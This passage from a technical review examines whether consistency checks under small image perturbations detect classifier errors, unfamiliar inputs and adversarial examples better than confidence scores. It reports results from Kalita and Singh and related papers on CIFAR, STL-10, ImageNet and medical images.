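Rearranging the second line gives Δ_b − Δₐ ≥ zₐ − z_b, so Δ_b − Δₐ must be at least γ. The gap between two numbers is also limited by their size. Since (Δₐ + Δ_b)² can't be negative, (Δ_b − Δₐ)² is at most 2(Δₐ² + Δ_b²). Writing ‖Δ‖ for the size of the whole change, √(Σₖ Δₖ²), a flip therefore requires

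γ ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖

For example, a scan might have logits of 4.0 for pneumonia, 2.5 for normal and 0 for lesion, giving a margin of 1.5. Blurring it changes the logits by −1.0, +0.8 and 0. The size of this change is √(1.00 + 0.64) = 1.28, and multiplying by √2 gives a bound of 1.81. The margin is below this bound, so the prediction can flip. The new logits are 3.0, 3.3 and 0, so the prediction changes from "pneumonia" to "normal".

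A flip is possible when the margin is below the bound, but not guaranteed. If the blur had changed the logits by +1.0, −0.8 and 0, the bound would still be 1.81, but pneumonia's lead would have grown. A margin above the bound rules out a flip, so a scan with logits of 4, 1 and 0, which has a margin of 3, would keep its label under the same change.

The inequality follows from arithmetic, so it holds for any classifier and any change to the image. Kalita and Singh found no violations in their data, which they treat only as a check that their code worked. The inequality is useful because it separates two causes of a flip, the margin and the change in the logits. The margin is already available from the original output, so a consistency check can add information only through the change in the logits.

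### When stability adds nothing

Whether the change is informative depends on how right and wrong predictions move. Let Z be 1 if a prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let Δ₁ to Δ_K be the logit changes for the K altered copies. Kalita and Singh prove that label stability S and confidence deviation D add nothing to the original logits z if

(Δ₁, …, Δ_K) ⊥ Z | z

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". In words, among images with the same original logits, those the classifier gets right and those it gets wrong must be equally likely to move in any given way. It then follows that

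P(Z = 1 | z, S, D) = P(Z = 1 | z)

A classifier might assign identical logits to 100 scans and get 80 right and 20 wrong. The table shows two ways a slight blur might affect its predictions.

| | Right predictions that flip | Wrong predictions that flip | Accuracy if flipped | Accuracy if not flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur affects both equally | 8 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 80% | 80% |
| Blur affects errors more | 4 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 33% | 86% |

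A flip in the first row is not evidence about whether the original prediction was right, but a flip in the second row is strong evidence of an error, and the original logits could not have provided that evidence.

The theorem compares consistency with the best score computable from the original logits, which MSP only approximates. A consistency score could therefore beat MSP even when the condition holds, if the approximation is poor. The theorem also doesn't establish that the condition holds for real images, which has to be tested experimentally.

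### Results on ordinary images

The table gives the AUROC for separating right from wrong predictions, averaged over each group. The last column shows how many times the consistency score beat MSP.

| Networks | MSP | Logit margin | Consistency score | Label stability | Consistency score ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional | 0.876 | 0.874 | 0.819 | 0.700 | 0 of 16 averages over seeds |
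| Frozen transformers | 0.891 | 0.895 | 0.855 | 0.707 | 6 of 36 runs |
| Trained on CIFAR-10 | 0.920 | 0.921 | 0.904 | 0.781 | 3 of 42 runs |
| Mixed collection | 0.865 | 0.870 | 0.778 | 0.704 | 0 of 39 runs |
| Small ensembles | 0.854 | – | 0.786 | 0.678 | 0 of 36 runs |

For the frozen convolutional networks, the consistency score was 0.057 below MSP (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.073), and it was lower on all four datasets. The gap was smallest, at 0.016, for the networks trained fully on CIFAR-10, so using frozen networks may make consistency checks look weaker than they are.

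The consistency score won in six transformer runs, all on STL-10. Those transformers were about 98% accurate, so each run had only around 20 errors to rank, and these wins could easily be chance. The margin still beat the consistency score on average in these tests.

The measured gain depends heavily on the choice of baseline. For the frozen convolutional networks, energy had an AUROC of only 0.784, so a study that compared the consistency score with energy alone would have reported a gain of 0.034, with a confidence interval that includes zero. Kalita and Singh attribute energy's low AUROC to the new final layers, which leave the scale of the logits uncalibrated.

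Refining the consistency score didn't close its gap with MSP. Confidence deviation can miss a change of label. Tracking the probability of the original class fixes this, but it left the AUROC for the frozen convolutional networks almost unchanged, at 0.817. Comparing the whole set of class probabilities gave 0.828, and rescaling the confidence deviation gave 0.833, still more than 0.04 below MSP. Changing the weight between label stability and confidence deviation made almost no difference, even when Kalita and Singh picked the best weight using the test data.

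For the networks trained on CIFAR-10, raising the strength of all six changes through five levels lowered the AUROC of the consistency score from 0.903 to 0.755. When Kalita and Singh used separate images to choose the level, they picked the mildest in 40 of 42 runs. Since they tested nothing milder, even milder changes might have done slightly better.

The checks are also slow. Seven passes should take about seven times as long as one, but the measured slowdown ranged from 7.9 times for VGG-16, a large network, to 15.2 times for MobileNetV2, a small one. Producing the altered copies probably accounts for the difference, since it takes the same time for either network and so slows the faster one by a larger factor.

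### Comparing images with the same margin

A weak score can still add information to a strong one, so a low AUROC alone doesn't prove that a score is redundant. Kalita and Singh tested the redundancy condition more directly. In each of the 84 runs with frozen convolutional networks and transformers, they sorted the images by margin into ten equal groups. Within each group, they measured how well the size of the logit change separated right from wrong predictions.

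The average AUROC was 0.515, barely better than guessing, and it was above 0.5 in only 37 of the 84 runs. Label stability reached 0.535 within the groups. Right and wrong predictions with similar margins moved by similar amounts, so most of the predictions that flipped had small margins and could have been flagged from the margin alone.

When the scores were combined, consistency again contributed little beyond confidence. Adding label stability to a statistical model that already used MSP and the margin raised the AUROC by 0.001, and adding confidence deviation as well left it 0.001 below its original value. Label stability and the margin had an average rank correlation of 0.55, which fell to 0.07 after accounting for MSP.

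This also explains why the consistency score is worse than MSP rather than equal to it. If the logit changes are unrelated to correctness, the number of flips is a noisy measurement of the margin. Counting flips across six copies gives a rougher ranking than the margin itself, which can be calculated exactly from the original output.

The fixed-margin test measures the size of the logit change but not its direction, which also affects whether a prediction flips. Each group held 100 images, and the test left out groups with fewer than five right or five wrong predictions. Errors are rare among predictions with large margins, so the test probably covers few confident errors, which are the ones a check would be most useful for finding.

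A separate comparison partly addresses the second gap. Among predictions with an MSP of at least 0.90 (about 600 images per run, with 15 errors), the AUROC was 0.508 for label stability, 0.692 for the consistency score and 0.773 for the margin. The consistency score therefore carries some information about confident errors, but less than the margin.

### Averaging the copies

For Kalita and Singh's networks trained on CIFAR-10, the average confidence over several altered copies of an image beat MSP on ordinary images, with an AUROC of 0.939 compared with 0.920. Before running their tests on attacked and unfamiliar images, they had predicted that no score based on altered copies would do this. The gain over MSP is similar to the 0.011 that Bahat and Shakhnarovich reported in 2020 for a different average on CIFAR-10.

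The copies in this test were mirror images and two-pixel shifts, not the six changes used for the consistency score. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the type of change differs as well as the formula. The mixed collection allows a better comparison of formulas. There, average confidence over the mirrored and shifted copies scored 0.865, the same as MSP, while agreement between the copies' labels scored only 0.742.

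Kalita and Singh suggest that averaging predictions gives a better estimate of the class probabilities, while agreement between predictions is a second, noisier measure of the same information. Suppose a classifier gives one scan a 0.70 probability of pneumonia, but the probabilities it would give slightly shifted copies average 0.85. The 0.70 may partly depend on the scan's exact position, and averaging reduces that effect.

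But the average also uses the altered copies, so its success complicates the conclusion that they add no information. The redundancy argument applies to any score calculated from the original logits and their changes, including an average. If mirrored and shifted copies met the condition, averaging could beat MSP only by making better use of information already in the original logits. Alternatively, right and wrong predictions may respond differently to mirroring and shifting. The fixed-margin test can't rule this out, because it used frozen networks and the other six changes.

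Averaging does not reliably help either. It brought no gain in the mixed collection, and *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* warns that it can hurt the classification of small medical images.

### Why earlier studies found larger gains

Most of the gains in *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations*, which seem to contradict these results, came from a detector trained on labelled errors. *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations* (Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich, 2019) also reports results for a fixed score, the divergence between the outputs for the original and its altered copies. The table combines the two papers' AUROCs for the same classifiers.

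| Dataset | MSP | Fixed divergence | Detector, original logits only | Detector, original and copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 0.806 | 0.814 | 0.813 | 0.846 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.834 | 0.835 | 0.848 | 0.864 |
| ImageNet | 0.842 | 0.852 | 0.866 | 0.875 |

The fixed divergence beat MSP by between 0.001 and 0.010. On two other classifiers, which had extra training against deliberately altered images, it was worse by 0.012 on STL-10 and 0.017 on CIFAR-100. These results conflict little with Kalita and Singh's findings on fixed scores. They also tested a divergence of this kind on CIFAR-10 and found that it didn't beat MSP.

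The last two columns separate the effect of the copies from that of the labelled errors. The copies account for 0.009 of the 0.033 total gain on ImageNet, about half the gain on CIFAR-100, and most of it on STL-10, where they added 0.033. That is much more than the 0.001 that label stability added in Kalita and Singh's tests, so labelled errors can't be the whole explanation.

No experiment has separated the remaining causes, but there are several plausible ones:

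- **More detailed inputs.** For STL-10, the detector receives 30 logits per image and can learn any pattern in them. Kalita and Singh added only one or two summary numbers to a simple statistical model. The detector can also learn to average the copies, so its gain needn't come from their disagreement.
- **Different changes.** The detector's copies include a mirror image, which was the most useful single change on STL-10. The average that beat MSP on CIFAR-10 also used mirror images, but the six mild changes don't include one.
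- **Weaker classifiers.** The STL-10 classifier behind the detector was about 72% accurate, while the frozen convolutional networks were about 95% accurate on the same dataset. MSP had an AUROC of 0.806 for the former and 0.950 for the latter, which leaves much less room for improvement.

Work by Shin and Kim gives some outside support to the third explanation. They combined MSP with a distance between representations and found that the gain shrank as MSP improved. One comparison used two versions of the same vision transformer that differed only in their final training. On shifted images, the gain was 0.0042 for the version with the weaker MSP and 0.0008 for the other. Their method doesn't alter the input, so applying this pattern to altered copies is an inference. The three datasets in the table fit this pattern, since the copies helped most on STL-10, where MSP was weakest, and least on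 ImageNet, where it was strongest.

A trained detector therefore needs to be compared with another trained detector that uses only the original logits. If it is compared only with MSP, any gain from training on labelled errors is wrongly attributed to the altered copies.

### A certificate of stability

The flip inequality has a practical use even though stability is a poor detector of errors. Some users need to know that a prediction won't change when a scanner adds a little noise or software compresses the file. Kalita and Singh propose a certificate that identifies such predictions from the margin on the new image, without making altered copies of it.

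It uses conformal prediction, a family of methods that turn past measurements into a guarantee about the next case. The steps are:

1. Collect a set of calibration images, which don't need labels, and make the six altered copies of each.
2. For each image, find the largest logit change among the copies and multiply its size by √2. Call the result R.
3. Choose an acceptable failure rate β. With n calibration images, sort the values of R from low to high and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − β), rounded up. This is the threshold q.
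4. Certify a new prediction if its margin is greater than q.

With 1,000 calibration images and β = 0.05, the position is 950.95, which rounds up to 951. Suppose the 951st value is 2.8. A scan with logits of 4, 1 and 0 has a margin of 3, so it gets a certificate. The scan with logits of 4.0, 2.5 and 0 has a margin of 1.5, so it doesn't get one.

If a certified prediction flips, the flip inequality implies that its R is at least as large as its margin, and so greater than q. Only 50 of the 1,001 positions in the ranking are above q, and the new image is equally likely to land in any position. The chance that the new image is certified and its prediction flips is therefore at most 50/1,001, or just under 5%.

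This reasoning requires the new image to come from the same population as the calibration images. The calibration images for the retinal scans had a different mix of diagnoses, so the guarantee doesn't formally apply to those scans, although it held in practice. The guarantee also covers only the six changes at the tested strengths.

The table gives averages over 84 runs with frozen networks.

| Allowed rate β | Images certified | Images certified that flipped | Accuracy when certified | Accuracy otherwise |
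|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.6% | 0.00% | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| 5% | 23.2% | 0.02% | 98.9% | 82.6% |
| 10% | 29.5% | 0.05% | 99.2% | 81.4% |

The guarantee held in every run, but the third column is a share of all images, not just the certified ones. If 23.2% of images are certified and the guarantee allows up to 5% of all images to be certified and still flip, more than a fifth of the certified predictions could flip without breaking it. The actual share was about 0.1%.

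The guarantee can even be trivial. At β = 5%, the convolutional networks certified only 1.2% of CIFAR-10 images, so the rate of certified flips couldn't have exceeded 1.2%. The certificate is far more useful for transformers on STL-10, which certified 63.5% of images.

A certificate does not guarantee that a prediction is correct. It uses no labels, so changing the true diagnosis of every calibration image would not change the threshold. A healthy patient's scan with logits of 12 for pneumonia, 2 for normal and 0 for lesion would have a margin of 10 and could get a certificate. Stable errors like this are common on the retinal scans.

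Certified predictions are highly accurate because they have large margins, and predictions with large margins are usually right. For error detection, the certificate is a threshold on the margin, so it ranks images no better than the margin does. A user with some labelled cases could instead choose a threshold directly for the desired error rate.

### Larger images and other networks

Kalita and Singh worked mostly with small images. The retinal scans are 28 pixels wide, and the scene photographs are 150. Their larger networks were pretrained on ImageNet and then frozen, but no experiment used ImageNet's 1,000-class task. The closest comparison at that scale comes from Bahat and colleagues, whose fixed divergence beat MSP by 0.010 on ImageNet. The gain is small and comes from a single network, but it suggests that the deficit on small images may not carry over to ImageNet.

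Chapagai and colleagues provide an independent test on chest radiographs, using larger images (320 pixels wide) and fully trained networks. They measured how much each network's output changed when they mirrored the radiograph, and compared this with the distance between the output and the network's decision threshold, which serves as the margin here. The table gives the AUROC for detecting errors at the hospital where the networks were trained.

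| Network and type of error | Margin | Mirror agreement | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, false findings | 0.646 | 0.549 | 0.646 |
| DenseNet-121, missed findings | 0.830 | 0.720 | 0.831 |
| ViT-B/16, false findings | 0.660 | 0.579 | 0.661 |
| ViT-B/16, missed findings | 0.817 | 0.719 | 0.818 |

Mirror agreement added at most 0.001. A lack of data is an unlikely explanation, since the results cover more than 9,000 positive findings and 120,000 negative ones per network. But the margin in this study already averages the outputs for the original and mirrored radiographs. The test therefore shows that disagreement added little or nothing to that average, and leaves open whether the mirror image itself was useful. Training on mirrored radiographs may also have made the networks less sensitive to mirroring. In addition, the labels at this hospital came from written reports and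 contain errors.

Shin and Kim found a similar redundancy inside networks trained on ImageNet. The representation in their main vision transformer has 768 dimensions, and for very small movements MSP responds to only one direction among them, so the many other directions could in principle carry signals that MSP misses. Measuring an image's distance from training examples of its predicted class, instead of from all training examples, raised the AUROC by 0.056 when distance was the only score. The gain fell to about 0.002 when they combined distance with MSP, which suggests that most of what the better distance measure detected was already in MSP.

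Confidence can also predict stability. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) studied models that answer questions about medical images, and altered the answer options using "none of the above". Correct answers with higher uncertainty on the original question were more likely to become wrong after the change. How well uncertainty predicted this depended on the model, the uncertainty measure and the type of change, so a single confidence score can't always replace a test of stability.

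## How do the checks perform on noisy, unfamiliar and deliberately altered inputs?

Consistency checks can beat confidence scores on noisy images and on images altered by standard attacks, but they usually don't on images from unfamiliar classes. Noise and attacks can make a classifier confident in the wrong class. A small change to the image may then affect right and wrong predictions differently even when their logits are the same, in which case the redundancy condition from the previous section fails.

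Some of the tests below measure error detection, while others measure how well a score separates ordinary images from unfamiliar or altered ones, regardless of what the classifier predicts.

### Noisy images

Kalita and Singh tested error detection on CIFAR-10-C, a public collection of CIFAR-10 test images with 19 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital corruption, each at five strengths. Across all the corruptions, the consistency score had an AUROC of 0.828 for the 14 networks trained fully on CIFAR-10, slightly below the 0.835 of MSP.

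That average combines very different results. On the four kinds of noise, the consistency score beat the logit margin by 0.05 to 0.11. It was about 0.04 worse on blurred images, and about equal or worse on weather and digital effects.

Of the six changes in the check, a slight blur helped most on noisy images. It replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its eight neighbours. This leaves larger shapes mostly intact and, if the noise is independent across pixels, lowers the standard deviation of the noise by about 36%. A prediction that depended on the noise is therefore more likely to change than one that depended on the object.

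Suppose a classifier gives two noisy photographs the same logits, 3 for bird and 1 for airplane. The first photograph shows a bird, but the second shows an airplane that the noise makes look like a bird. After the blur, the logits are 3.1 and 0.8 for the first photograph and 1.4 and 2.2 for the second. The second photograph's label changes from bird to airplane, which exposes the error. No score based only on the original logits could have done this, because they were the same for both photographs.

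A score based on the blur alone had an AUROC of 0.878 on noisy images, compared with 0.753 for the margin. This gain of 0.125 is larger than the full consistency score's gain on any of the four kinds of noise, so the other five changes probably made the full score less effective. The blur may also explain the poor results on blurred images, since blurring them again removes little.

Adding consistency measures to a detector that already used confidence helped most on the corruptions where the model was most overconfident. Across the 19 corruptions, the improvement had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the amount by which average confidence exceeded accuracy. On noisy images, that gap was 0.38.

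That detector learned from predictions labelled right or wrong. For each set of training data, the table shows how much the consistency measures added to its AUROC on noisy images.

| Training data | Gain on noisy images |
|---|---|
| The same kind of noise | 0.13 |
| Other corruptions, including other kinds of noise | 0.067 |
| Blur, weather and digital effects only | 0.002 |
| Ordinary images only | 0.009 |

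The gain nearly vanished when the training data contained no noise. On blurred images, a detector trained on the other corruption families did 0.046 worse with the consistency measures than without them.

Kalita and Singh conclude that consistency measures help only under a shift that someone has already observed and labelled. This is true of the trained detector but too strong for the blur score, which can rank predictions without labelled errors. A hospital could use the blur score as soon as it knew that its scanner's images had become noisy rather than blurred. On blurred images, the margin is the safer choice.

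Consistency checks performed less well on the frozen convolutional networks. On six corruptions that Kalita and Singh generated themselves, the consistency score had an AUROC of 0.737, compared with 0.815 for MSP. Adding label stability and confidence deviation to a detector based on MSP and the margin left its AUROC at 0.814.

Consistency was also a poor way to estimate overall accuracy on corrupted images without labels. One method sets a score threshold on labelled ordinary images so that the share of images above it matches the accuracy, then uses the share of corrupted images above that threshold as the estimate. The estimate was off by an average of 4.9 percentage points with MSP as the score and 12.4 points with the consistency score. The latter was worse than using the average confidence as the estimate, which was off by 9.1 points.

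### Where noise ends and unfamiliarity begins

Enough corruption makes a familiar image unfamiliar, because nothing recognisable is left. Techapanurak, Dang and Okatani (2021), in *Bridging In- and Out-of-distribution Samples for Their Better Discriminability*, treat this as a matter of degree. They applied 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths to training images and measured how accurately an ordinary network classified them under each of the 75 combinations. The closer the accuracy is to guessing, the more of the images' content the corruption has destroyed.

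They then trained a new network with labels that reflect the first network's accuracy under each corruption. If the first network was 60% accurate under some corruption, a cat image with that corruption is labelled 0.6 for "cat", with the remaining 0.4 spread evenly over the other classes. Simpler treatments had drawbacks. For example, counting every corrupted image as out-of-distribution (OOD) improved OOD detection but lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 79.2% to 76.6%, since many mildly corrupted images were still recognisable.

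Most OOD tests take their unfamiliar images from another dataset to avoid borderline cases. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, common choices are house numbers, which look very different from the training images, and CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other things.

### Energy and Mahalanobis scores

Two standard OOD scores use only the original image. Energy, in the form given in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) with the temperature set to 1, combines all the logits:

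energy = −ln Σₖ exp(zₖ)

A network tends to produce larger logits for familiar images, and larger logits mean lower energy. For example, logits of 4, 1 and 0 have an energy of −4.07, while logits of 2, 1 and 0 have an energy of −2.41.

Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's representation h is from the nearest class centre μₖ, taking into account how much the training images vary in each direction:

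distance² = minₖ (h − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μₖ)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records that variation. Suppose the training images have a standard deviation of 4 along one axis and 1 along the other, and the axes are uncorrelated. By this measure, a representation 4 units from the centre along the first axis has a distance of 1, while one 3 units away along the second has a distance of 3. The second is more unusual, even though its Euclidean distance from the centre is smaller.

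Kalita and Singh compared these scores with their consistency measures on 1,000 images from each unfamiliar dataset. The table gives the AUROC for separating the unfamiliar images from CIFAR-10 images.

| Score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.890 | 0.853 |
| Energy | 0.889 | 0.853 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.889 | 0.801 |
| Consistency score, six changes | 0.841 | 0.844 |
| Consistency score, random noise only | 0.910 | 0.846 |
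| Label stability | 0.684 | 0.725 |
| Embedding drift | 0.768 | 0.811 |

The full consistency score performed worse than energy and Mahalanobis distance on house numbers and worse than MSP on CIFAR-100, as Kalita and Singh predicted before running the test. If a house number falls deep inside the model's region for "truck", the model still labels it "truck" after every mild change.

They had not predicted the result for random noise. With random noise as the only change, the score beat MSP on house numbers in 39 of 42 runs but did slightly worse than MSP on CIFAR-100. The favourable result comes from a single unfamiliar dataset, so it needs repeating on others before anyone relies on it.

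As with any OOD detector, finding the house numbers would still miss the network's errors on ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

### Testing for an expected change

Some changes to the input should alter a model's output in a predictable way. A model that estimates how far a picture has been turned, for example, should give a different answer after a rotation. This property is called equivariance. For a change g to the input and a matching change g′ to the output, an equivariant model f satisfies

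f(g(x)) = g′(f(x))

Label stability is a special case of equivariance in which the output should not change at all. *iDECODe* (Kaur, Jha and colleagues, 2022) uses the general property to detect unfamiliar inputs. A model learns equivariance from its training images, so its outputs may not be equivariant on images unlike them.

For CIFAR-10, they trained a separate model to work out how an image had been scaled, rotated and distorted. The check then has three steps:

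1. Apply several random transformations to the new image and add up the model's errors in estimating them.
2. Compare the total with the totals for a set of familiar calibration images. With k of these images, calculate p = (number with a total at least as large + 1) / (k + 1).
3. Flag the image if p is below a chosen limit.

If 19 of 999 calibration images have a total at least as large as the new image's, p is 20/1,000 = 0.02. With a limit of 0.05, the check flags the image. Like the certificate of stability, the check uses conformal prediction, which guarantees that it flags at most 5% of familiar images on average, but there is no guarantee on the share of unfamiliar images it catches.

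The table compares the AUROC of iDECODe with that of MSP for five unfamiliar datasets. LSUN and Places365 are collections of scenes.

| Unfamiliar images | MSP | 1 transformation | 5 transformations | 20 transformations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.879 | 0.929 | 0.957 | 0.965 |
| LSUN | 0.899 | 0.795 | 0.860 | 0.879 |
| ImageNet | 0.873 | 0.822 | 0.880 | 0.896 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.831 | 0.726 | 0.780 | 0.799 |
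| Places365 | 0.835 | 0.969 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Using more transformations helped on nearly every dataset, because an unfamiliar image may by chance behave like a familiar one under a single transformation but is less likely to do so under 20. But iDECODe performed worse than MSP on CIFAR-100, where the unfamiliar images most resemble the training data.

The MSP baseline is probably weak. Kaur and colleagues obtained it by training a small classifier on top of the frozen model that estimates transformations, and its AUROC of 0.831 on CIFAR-100 is below the 0.853 that Kalita and Singh found for ordinary networks. The near-perfect result on Places365 could be due to a simple difference between the two datasets, such as how the images were resized, but the paper doesn't examine this.

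For sound recordings, Kaur and colleagues measured how much an ordinary classifier's output changed when they masked parts of the recording. This check had an average AUROC of 0.601 with 20 masks, compared with 0.553 for maximum softmax probability (MSP), so both performed poorly.

They also found that Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure that compares whole output distributions, worked relatively badly. A likely reason is that a classifier can spread its probability almost evenly over the classes both before and after an unfamiliar input changes. The two outputs are then nearly identical, so the input looks consistent even though the classifier cannot identify it.

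### Recent perturbation-based OOD detectors

Newer detectors look for the change that affects an input most instead of using fixed changes such as a blur. Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, propose one called PRO. It makes a few tiny changes to the image, each chosen to lower the confidence score, and keeps the lowest score it finds:

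PRO score = minimum of score(x + δ) over small changes δ

Confidence usually falls further on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. Suppose a familiar image starts at 0.95 and drops to 0.93, while an unfamiliar one starts at 0.96 and drops to 0.80. The original scores rank the unfamiliar image as more trustworthy, but the PRO scores reverse the order.

ODIN, an older method, changes the image to *raise* the model's confidence. Chen and colleagues argue that this backfires on unfamiliar images that resemble the training data, because it makes the model highly confident about some that it wasn't confident about before. The table gives the AUROC for ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, and its last column is the average over six unfamiliar datasets.

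| Score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.915 | 0.872 | 0.898 |
| Energy | 0.918 | 0.864 | 0.900 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.912 | 0.836 | 0.879 |
| ODIN | 0.846 | 0.822 | 0.863 |
| Generalised entropy | 0.920 | 0.872 | 0.903 |
| PRO with MSP | 0.924 | 0.882 | 0.901 |
| PRO with generalised entropy | 0.944 | 0.895 | 0.918 |
| Distance to nearest training images | 0.927 | 0.897 | 0.922 |

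Applying PRO to MSP raised the average AUROC by only about 0.002, but it helped more at a practical threshold. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, PRO reduced the share of CIFAR-100 images that MSP accepted from 53% to 38%. Measuring the distance to the nearest training images worked slightly better than PRO on average, but it requires storing representations of the training images.

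PRO worked best on networks trained to resist corruption. With one such network, PRO with generalised entropy had an average AUROC of 0.950, compared with 0.921 for generalised entropy alone and 0.933 for the nearest-neighbour distance. It barely helped with networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. On ImageNet, methods that modify the network's activations did better than PRO. Chen and colleagues found that as the number of classes grows, the network's confidence on familiar images also becomes less stable, which removes the difference that PRO relies on.

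Their tests cover only the detection of unfamiliar images, so they leave open whether PRO would find ordinary errors.

Several detectors from 2026 measure stability in other ways. *TriScore* (2026) combines energy, a test of how close the input is to a class border, and a consistency check that uses a mirror image and a slightly cropped copy. The consistency check compares the full output distributions, not only the predicted classes. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) measures how stable the OOD score is around an input, to resist attackers who try to make unfamiliar images look familiar. *When Confidence Lacks Concepts* (2026) moves the image's representation, not the image itself, in directions associated with particular classes and measures how much the logits change.

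Two other results from 2026 are less encouraging. *Perturb and Correct* makes an ensemble by perturbing one trained network. Without the method's correction step, the ensemble had an AUROC of 0.725 on unfamiliar images similar to the training data, compared with 0.735 for MSP. The correction raised the ensemble's AUROC to 0.765, but Mahalanobis distance reached 0.788 without an ensemble.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) examines detectors that switch off parts of a network at random and measure how far the representation moves. An earlier audit found that these detectors did badly on unfamiliar inputs close to the training data. The paper attributes this to a mistake in the benchmark, which included examples of the supposedly unfamiliar class in the data used to fit the detector. Even after the mistake was corrected, recording the movement in more detail did not improve detection.

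### Deliberately altered images and feature squeezing

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. The alteration to an image is often too small for a person to notice. Researchers set a limit on its size, called a budget. Colour values usually run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 2/255 allows each value to change by at most 2.

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, proposed an early consistency check for such images. It simplifies the image in ways that should remove a small alteration, then compares the classifier's outputs before and after. They used two kinds of simplification:

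- **Fewer colour levels.** On handwritten digits, each pixel becomes either black (0) or white (1). If an attacker raises a pixel from 0.1 to 0.4, it still becomes 0, which removes the alteration.
- **Smoothing.** One version replaces each pixel with the median of a small neighbourhood. Another averages similar patches from different parts of the image.

The score is the sum of the absolute differences between the class probabilities for the original and simplified images. It ranges from 0, for identical outputs, to 2, for full confidence in two different classes. With several simplifications, the check uses the highest score. Suppose the probabilities are 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 for the original image and 0.20, 0.70 and 0.10 for the simplified one. The differences are 0.75, 0.67 and 0.08, so the score is 1.50. The check would reject this image at the CIFAR-10 threshold of 1.14, which was chosen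 so that no more than 5% of the ordinary images used for tuning scored above it.

Median smoothing raised the CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on altered images from 2% with no simplification to 77%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary images from 95% to 89%. The table shows how well the full check detected successful attacks, using the best combination of simplifications for each dataset.

| Dataset | Altered images detected | Ordinary images rejected | AUROC |
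|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.2% | 4.0% | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.5% | 4.9% | 0.957 |
| ImageNet | 85.9% | 8.3% | 0.942 |

These were strong results in 2017, but they varied by attack. The check detected only 21% of successful CIFAR-10 examples from one of the oldest attacks and 55% from another. Xu and colleagues suspected that these two attacks were harder to undo because they altered the images more.

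The attacks in the table were also designed without knowledge of the check. Other researchers had defeated an earlier version of the check in every attempt on handwritten digits. When Xu and colleagues repeated that test on their own detector, up to 68% of attacks succeeded, but many of the resulting images were visibly damaged. When the size of the alterations was kept within a common limit, at most 1% of attacks succeeded. The test used only one attack method and only images of digits.

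### Detecting standard attacks

Kalita and Singh tested their checks on the 14 CIFAR-10 networks using a standard attack that was not designed to evade the checks. The table gives the AUROC for separating altered images from ordinary ones at three attack budgets.

| Score | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.723 | 0.800 | 0.875 |
| Consistency score, six changes | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
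| Consistency score, random noise only | 0.583 | 0.224 | 0.061 |
| Embedding drift | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |

MSP did worse than guessing because the attack makes the network assign a very high probability to the wrong class, so altered images score as more trustworthy than ordinary ones. The consistency score beat MSP in all 42 runs at every budget. Embedding drift under the same six changes did better still, probably because it also detects shifts in the embedding that don't change the label or the highest probability.

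An AUROC far below 0.5 is still informative, because the ranking can be reversed. At the largest budget, flagging the most confident predictions instead of the least confident would raise the AUROC from 0.023 to 0.977, higher than any score in the table. But this rule would reject the ordinary predictions most likely to be right, and an attacker could avoid it by stopping once the model's confidence reached a normal level.

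The best change depends on the type of abnormal input. Random noise gave the highest score on house numbers but failed against attacks, and blur was the most useful change on noisy images. A user who doesn't know which type to expect can't choose the best change in advance.

The consistency score also separated right from wrong predictions on a mixture of ordinary images and images altered with the smallest attack budget, with an AUROC of 0.87 compared with 0.32 for MSP.

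iDECODe also did well against standard attacks. With five transformations, its AUROC was between 0.950 and 0.966 for four attacks on two CIFAR-10 classifiers. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which had learned from examples of one of those attacks, reached 0.999 on that attack but only 0.78 on another for the same classifier.

### Attackers who know about the check

A detector that works against attackers who are unaware of it may fail once they take it into account. Kalita and Singh tested this on four networks with an attack that tries both to fool the classifier and to keep the new prediction stable. They varied the attack's emphasis on stability. Success in the table means that the attack changed the network's prediction.

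| Budget | Effort to avoid the check | Attack success | AUROC for altered images | AUROC for errors, consistency | AUROC for errors, MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | None | 98% | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 4/255 | Moderate | 70% | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.23 |
| 4/255 | High | 6% | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| 8/255 | None | 100% | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| 8/255 | Moderate | 86% | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| 8/255 | High | 9% | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.43 |

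With high effort, the attacker pushed detection far below chance, because the altered images became more stable than ordinary ones. But only 6% and 9% of these attacks fooled the network. Kalita and Singh conclude that this attacker can fool the network or keep the altered images stable, but rarely both.

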